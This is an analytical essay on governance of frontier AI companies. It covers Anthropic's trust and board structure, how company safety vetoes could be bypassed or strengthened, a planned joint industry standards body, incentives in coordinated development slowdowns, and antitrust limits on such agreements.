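Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. Under the 2025 versions, which the company has since replaced, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, before going ahead. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval after consultation with the trust.

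Requiring two people's approval resembles giving each of them a veto, but the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company. He had the technical knowledge to understand the tests, but not the independence from the company that Schuett and colleagues want in an outside reviewer.

The trust is more independent. Anthropic describes it as five trustees who have experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and who are insulated from any financial interest in the company. Its special class of shares, Class T, lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic has announced, for example, that the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board.

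Anthropic's 2026 registration statement, which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes how the trust's power fits with that of other shareholders.

| Holder | Votes | Direct power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors; generally no vote on other shareholder matters | None |
| Seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None through their shares |
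| Ordinary shareholders | 49.9% on general matters | None |

NDTV Profit points out that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. It also does not manage the company's daily operations, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trust would need to take several steps to stop a release against management's wishes.

1. The trustees learn of the planned release and judge it too dangerous.
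2. They persuade the directors they elected to intervene, or replace them with people who will.
3. The board orders management to stop, and dismisses the chief executive if necessary.

If the trustees decide by majority, three of the five must agree to replace a director, and enough directors must then agree to give the order. This process could work for a months-long dispute about the company's general approach to safety, but it is too slow for a model due out next week. Replacing directors after the release would not recall a model that people had already misused.

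The trust's power may matter more before a conflict begins. Directors who know that the trust can remove them have a reason to ask about its concerns, and a chief executive who expects the board to object may delay a release without being ordered to. Anthropic also asks the trust to advise the board and leadership on reducing the risks of AI. The trust appointed Narasimhan to the board. He now sits on its two-member safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. That committee is the one closest to release decisions.

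*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust's original rules also required the company to notify the trust before certain actions that could fundamentally change the company or its business. But they let a sufficiently large majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The trust's designers presented this as a safeguard in case the experimental structure failed.

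The founders' votes are a separate source of power. Any four of the seven founders control the group's 50.1 per cent of the votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. This protects the company from investors who might want faster releases. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the interests of the trust, the founders and other shareholders may differ, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the founders could keep their votes and elect the minority of directors that the trust does not choose.

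Anthropic's seven founders could also leave. They left OpenAI in 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, and built one of its main competitors. A trust that tried to replace Anthropic's leadership might therefore face the same threat of departures that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023.

Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, plans for handling dangerous capabilities go to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". The framework names several Google DeepMind and Google councils as examples but does not specify which makes the final decision. According to Schuett and colleagues, an earlier Google DeepMind committee that oversaw the company's human-rights policy had a key role in deciding how to release AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein structures. This is an example of an internal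 committee influencing how a company released a model, but not of one blocking a release that management wanted.

### Making a veto difficult to bypass

The bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic have had different weaknesses, and a stricter voting rule would not have fixed most of them.

| Body | Notice | Information | Independence | Consequence of bypassing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board | None before the India test, by Microsoft's account | Came from the companies it reviewed | Representatives of the two companies | None reported |
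| OpenAI's board in 2023 | None before ChatGPT, according to Toner | Depended heavily on Altman | Three of the six directors did not work for OpenAI | Dismissal, which staff and investors reversed |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Reviews major releases | Chair receives the same material as the company's board | Chair is outside the company's board | Possible action by the attorneys general |
| Anthropic's trust | Required before some major corporate actions | Regular release test results not guaranteed by its shares | Trustees have no financial stake | Loss of directors' seats |

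Reviewers need notice early enough to stop a launch without breaking promises to customers. A company could give that notice by registering each planned test or release with the board, including small tests in a single country. If Microsoft had needed to register the India test, the board could have objected before anyone used the model. Companies would resist registering every minor update, so the requirement might cover only models above a set capability and anything that gives the public access to them.

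Reviewers also need to see test results as soon as the safety team has them, not just a summary from the executive who wants the release. Two simple remedies are the 2023 plan to send reports to leadership and directors at the same time, and a right for safety staff to speak to the committee without their managers present. Reviewers must also be independent enough to act on what they learn, because a member whose job, shares or reappointment depends on the chief executive may find reasons to approve the release.

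None of this is enough if the company faces no penalty for bypassing the board. If a penalty exists, better information can make it effective without increasing it. Suppose obeying a veto would cost a company $100 million in lost sales, and ignoring it carries a $300 million penalty if discovered. If the chance of discovery is 25 per cent, the expected penalty is $75 million, and a company that cares only about money will ignore the board. If registration and direct reporting raise the chance to 50 per cent, the expected penalty is $150 million, and the company does better to obey.

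The penalty must also hold when the company fights it. In 2023 the directors fared worse than Altman after using their power, since he got his job back and three of them lost theirs. Conditions that outside officials enforce are harder to overturn, because employees can't remove an attorney general by threatening to quit. A technical barrier might also help. If a model could not go online without a digital signature from the safety committee, engineers would have to disable that control to bypass the committee, which would leave a record and involve more people who might refuse or report it.

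Competition makes it harder for a company to obey a safety veto. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its own requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that obeys a veto may lose customers to a rival that has no board with veto power, and its own staff may lose patience with the board. If several laboratories accepted the same reviews, as the planned Standards Authority might require, each would lose less by waiting.

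## How competing laboratories could decide in a joint standards body

Shared reviews are one attraction of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. But each of the three may want a veto over any rule that would hurt it more than its competitors.

### The plan up to December 2026

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* a US body that would test the most capable models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Laboratories would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would choose the benchmarks that define a "frontier" model and exempt all other models. The body could also coordinate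 a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis wanted federal oversight and a board that included independent technical experts and open-source representatives. He didn't specify a voting rule or how many seats each group would get. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

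The White House was soon reviewing a similar proposal (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), a draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, links the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House told the three laboratories to reach industry consensus before the government got involved. If that meant consensus across the whole industry, Meta and Nvidia could in practice veto federal oversight.

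The three companies carried on without the government. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, their body would:

- support outside organisations that test models before release
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- define what the laboratories' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice
- set qualifications for independent auditors

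Some members of the working group also want the standards body to run its own tests, because they think the US government's testing centre lacks the resources. The group has considered Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden, as possible chief executives. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. His expertise would be useful, but if he had a vote, it could hardly count as independent of all three founders.

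OpenAI confirmed the work in September, but none of the three companies appears to have announced a launch by early December 2026. A news aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but no company statement seems to support it. The body's board, membership terms, enforcement powers and voting rule are not public.

### FINRA's board and its outside veto

The plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

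FINRA's by-laws require its board to have more public governors than industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large firms. The firms don't vote on ordinary rules. FINRA's staff draft a rule, the board approves it by majority, and the SEC usually has to approve it before it takes effect. The SEC publishes the proposal for comment and must reject it if it conflicts with securities law. If the SEC misses its final deadline, which is at most 240 days after publication, the rule legally counts as approved.

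The SEC therefore has a veto over most new rules, but it can also add to, change or delete FINRA's rules. Unlike most veto holders, it can replace a lax rule with a stricter one. This gives FINRA's board a reason to act before the SEC does.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | about 3,000 firms | three founders; terms for others undecided |
| Board | more public than industry governors | not public |
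| Outside approval of rules | SEC | none |
| Cost of leaving | usually the whole brokerage business | mainly reputation |

Federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, so a firm that loses a vote can't simply leave. FINRA could also lose one of its 3,000 members without much damage. If one of three founders left the Standards Authority, it would take a large share of the world's most capable models with it.

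Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, originally wanted something closer to the US aviation regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he favoured a federal agency that could block a model's release from its first day. That would give the veto to the government rather than to rival laboratories.

### A strict testing rule among three founders

Suppose one of the three founders opposes a rule that would give outside testers six weeks with every new model. If the rule needs all three votes, that founder can block it or insist on a weaker version. If it needs only two, the other founders can pass it.

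Letting two firms outvote the third carries a different risk, because they might choose a rule that mainly burdens their competitor. Hassabis suggests, for example, that the body promote digital watermarks in AI-generated images. Google DeepMind already has a watermarking system, SynthID. Requiring watermarks might be sensible, but requiring one company's system would also benefit that company financially.

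Independent directors could judge such a rule with no product at stake. Suppose the board has seven members, one from each founder and four independents, and needs four votes to adopt a rule. Each independent director has an 80 per cent chance of supporting the six-week rule, whatever the others think.

| Founders opposed | All three founders must agree | Two of three founders | Chance of passing on the seven-member board |
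|---|---|---|---|
| None | passes | passes | 99.8% |
| One | fails | passes | 97% |
| Two | fails | fails | 82% |
| All three | fails | fails | 41% |

The independent directors matter most when at least two of the three founders dislike a rule. But the founders could regain influence through appointments. If each independent director needed the approval of all three, any founder could block candidates it expected to be strict. An outside committee could make the appointments instead, though the founders would probably still provide most of the money.

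A founding laboratory that loses a vote may leave the body. Suppose each week of testing costs it $30 million in delayed sales, while membership brings in $120 million from customers who want certified models. It would accept four weeks of testing but would leave rather than accept six, which would cost it $180 million. The other members could adopt the six-week rule and lose the founder, or settle for four weeks and keep it. The threat of leaving therefore gives the founder back part of the veto it lost under majority voting.

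If US law eventually required models to pass the body's tests, as Hassabis proposes, leaving the body would mean giving up the American market, so the founder would accept much more testing. For three companies this size, making the rules compulsory might raise the achievable standard more than changing the voting threshold would.

### A slowdown that starts only if everyone agrees

A slowdown is harder to adopt than a testing rule, because one laboratory that doesn't slow down can defeat its purpose. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on laboratories to improve their models more slowly so that safety research could catch up. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) summarises the three steps he proposed: outside evaluators with permanent access to each company, coordination among the leading laboratories, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian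 governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and it couldn't take the second without its rivals.

The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, but supporting a slowdown in public is easier than being the first to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. The next table shows a laboratory's monthly benefit in invented points.

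| This laboratory | The other two slow down | The others race |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 4 | 1 |

A laboratory gains a point by racing, whatever the others do. But if all three race, each gets one point a month instead of three.

A pledge that takes effect only when all three laboratories have signed would help. If the other two sign, the third can choose between a joint slowdown worth three points and a race worth one. If either of the others refuses, the third loses nothing by signing, because the pledge never takes effect. Requiring unanimity normally makes agreement harder, but here it also removes the risk that a laboratory slows down alone.

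The drawback is that one refusal keeps the race going. If each laboratory independently has a 90 per cent chance of signing, the chance that all sign is 73 per cent with three laboratories and 35 per cent with ten. A laboratory may refuse because it expects to take the lead soon, or because it doesn't think the danger is serious. Some will also worry about competitors outside the agreement. Axios reports that US laboratories and policymakers fear slowing down alone would let China take the lead.

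Under majority voting, if two of the three founders voted for a slowdown, the third could leave and keep going, and the other two would have little reason to hold back for long. A pledge could instead take effect once companies with, say, 80 per cent of the computing power used for frontier training had signed. The Kyoto Protocol similarly could not come into force until industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. An 80 per cent threshold would deny small laboratories a veto, but any company with more than a fifth of the computing power would still have one.

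Even after every laboratory signs an agreement to slow down, one can gain by secretly racing. Suppose the slowdown is meant to last twelve months, and everyone resumes racing as soon as someone discovers cheating. A laboratory that complies throughout earns three points a month, or 36 in total. One that cheats from the start earns four points a month until discovery and one point a month afterwards, so it gains only if the cheating stays hidden for more than eight months. If evaluators inside the company would notice within two months, a laboratory gains only by cheating during the last three months, when there is little cooperation left to lose. A slowdown without a fixed end date, or a penalty that applies after it ends, would reduce that temptation.

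The evaluators in Amodei's first step would therefore also make his second step credible. OpenAI has promised them the same kind of access as Anthropic has. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not provided all the employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Without that access, evaluators might not see a secret training run and so could not report it.

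The companies would also have to agree on how a slowdown ends. If ending it required unanimity, the most cautious laboratory could hold the others to it indefinitely, so the others might refuse to sign. If any one laboratory could end it, the slowdown would last only as long as the least patient one wanted. Independent directors could decide instead, but like any majority, they would have difficulty keeping an unwilling founding company from leaving.

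Amodei doesn't think voluntary agreement is enough. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him calling regulation the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In a second essay, on 30 November, he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He still opposes a full pause, mainly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first.

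### Forum shopping

A company that dislikes one standards body may find another that suits it better. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole analysed this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). In their model, a company wants users to adopt its technology and needs a body to vouch for it. A body that gives more weight to the company's interests will approve more readily, but users know this and trust its approval less. The company therefore picks the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade users.

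Suppose customers think a new AI model could be worth anything from −15 to +5 points, with every value equally likely. A strict body certifies only models with a positive value, so the developer has a 25 per cent chance of getting a certificate. A lenient body certifies anything above −5, so the developer has a 50 per cent chance. Models certified by the lenient body are worth zero on average, which is just enough for customers to accept them. A body that certified anything above −10 would be useless to the developer, because its certified models would be worth −2.5 on average and customers would ignore the certificate.

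A developer with a better reputation can choose an even friendlier body. If customers expect its model to be worth between −10 and +10, they will accept it even when the body certifies everything. Lerner and Tirole therefore predict that developers of weaker technologies will need stricter bodies or have to offer users concessions such as cheaper licences.

Benjamin Chiao, Lerner and Tirole compared these predictions with the rules of about sixty bodies in *The Rules of Standard-Setting Organizations* (2007). Bodies friendlier to technology owners required fewer concessions from them, and higher-quality standards tended to go to these friendlier bodies. Both findings fit the model, but a comparison of existing bodies can't show that companies chose them for these reasons.

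The model is less reassuring for safety than for technical quality. Customers will avoid a body that approves products which don't work, but they have less reason to avoid one that ignores harm to other people. A company that buys an AI model for its programmers may not care much whether the same model helps a stranger attack a hospital. Competition between safety bodies could therefore favour lax ones even if every customer were well informed.

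AI companies already have several forums to choose from. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Meta, Nvidia and the three founders, signed a voluntary White House accord. It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. A company can therefore say it has outside auditors without letting its competitors vote on what those auditors check.

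A separate declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security, commits its signatories to common technical standards and some independent testing. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it but Google and Meta did not. The three founders of the Standards Authority therefore don't always choose the same forum.

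### Objections from Meta and Cohere

Meta rejects common industry safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Zuckerberg argues that laboratories already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace. His argument is plausible when an unsafe model would mainly hurt the company's own customers and sales, but weaker when the harm falls on others or when a company hurries because it expects its rivals to.

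The founders reportedly don't expect to include Meta in the first round of assessments. Leaving it out would make unanimity easier to reach, but the body couldn't slow down the whole industry. Admitting Meta under a unanimity rule would give a veto to a company that opposes the body's purpose. Under majority voting, Meta could join without being able to block the others, but it would have little reason to join a body whose rules it expects to dislike.

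Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has the opposite complaint. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepts that AI needs guardrails and says the dispute is about who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere signed the Paris call, which also involves common standards, and this supports his account.

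Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this charge. It exempts models below the frontier, lets any developer qualify by meeting the benchmarks, and reserves places on the board for independent experts and open-source representatives. But the exemption would not help a smaller company about to reach the frontier, and the body would decide where the frontier begins. If only the three founders voted, they could move that threshold or set expensive tests just as a new competitor arrived. A few seats for outsiders wouldn't prevent this unless the outsiders' votes could change the result.

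### Antitrust limits on joint decisions

Gomez's use of the word "cartel" also raises a legal issue. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a coordinated slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would endanger public safety.

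Agreeing on how to test models is less legally risky than agreeing on when to release them, but companies can also break the law when they vote on technical standards. In 1980 a US fire-safety association was due to vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic pipes for wiring. Steel-pipe makers recruited 230 people to join and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel company in the case had no immunity from an antitrust claim, even though the association's rules had allowed what the companies did.

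FINRA has stronger protection from antitrust law because the SEC supervises it. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the fixed commissions that stock exchanges charged, since Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. The outside veto missing from the AI plan would therefore have helped protect the laboratories as well as restraining them.

US law offers private standards bodies partial protection. Courts weigh the benefits of a registered body's work against its harm to competition, and limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. To qualify, the body must be open, balance different interests, allow appeals and work by consensus. A closed body in which only three competitors vote would probably not qualify. Even when a body qualifies, the protection doesn't cover the companies taking part in it.

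Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei wants a narrow antitrust waiver so that laboratories can discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest laboratories, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

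The White House accord may give the companies some cover, because it says that they will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. It is doubtful that this provision will work as the waiver Amodei wanted, though the Center for AI Safety suggests that it could be the accord's most important part if it does. The government can decide not to bring a case, but the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' tacit approval did not legalize an unlawful agreement between oil companies. Private plaintiffs can also sue, and one lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

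The laboratories could lower the legal risk by giving up joint decisions. The Standards Authority would publish test methods and results, and each company would decide alone whether to release or delay its model. But each would again have to slow down without knowing whether the others will. A law that set the same limits for every frontier developer would avoid both problems, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making an agreement with each other.
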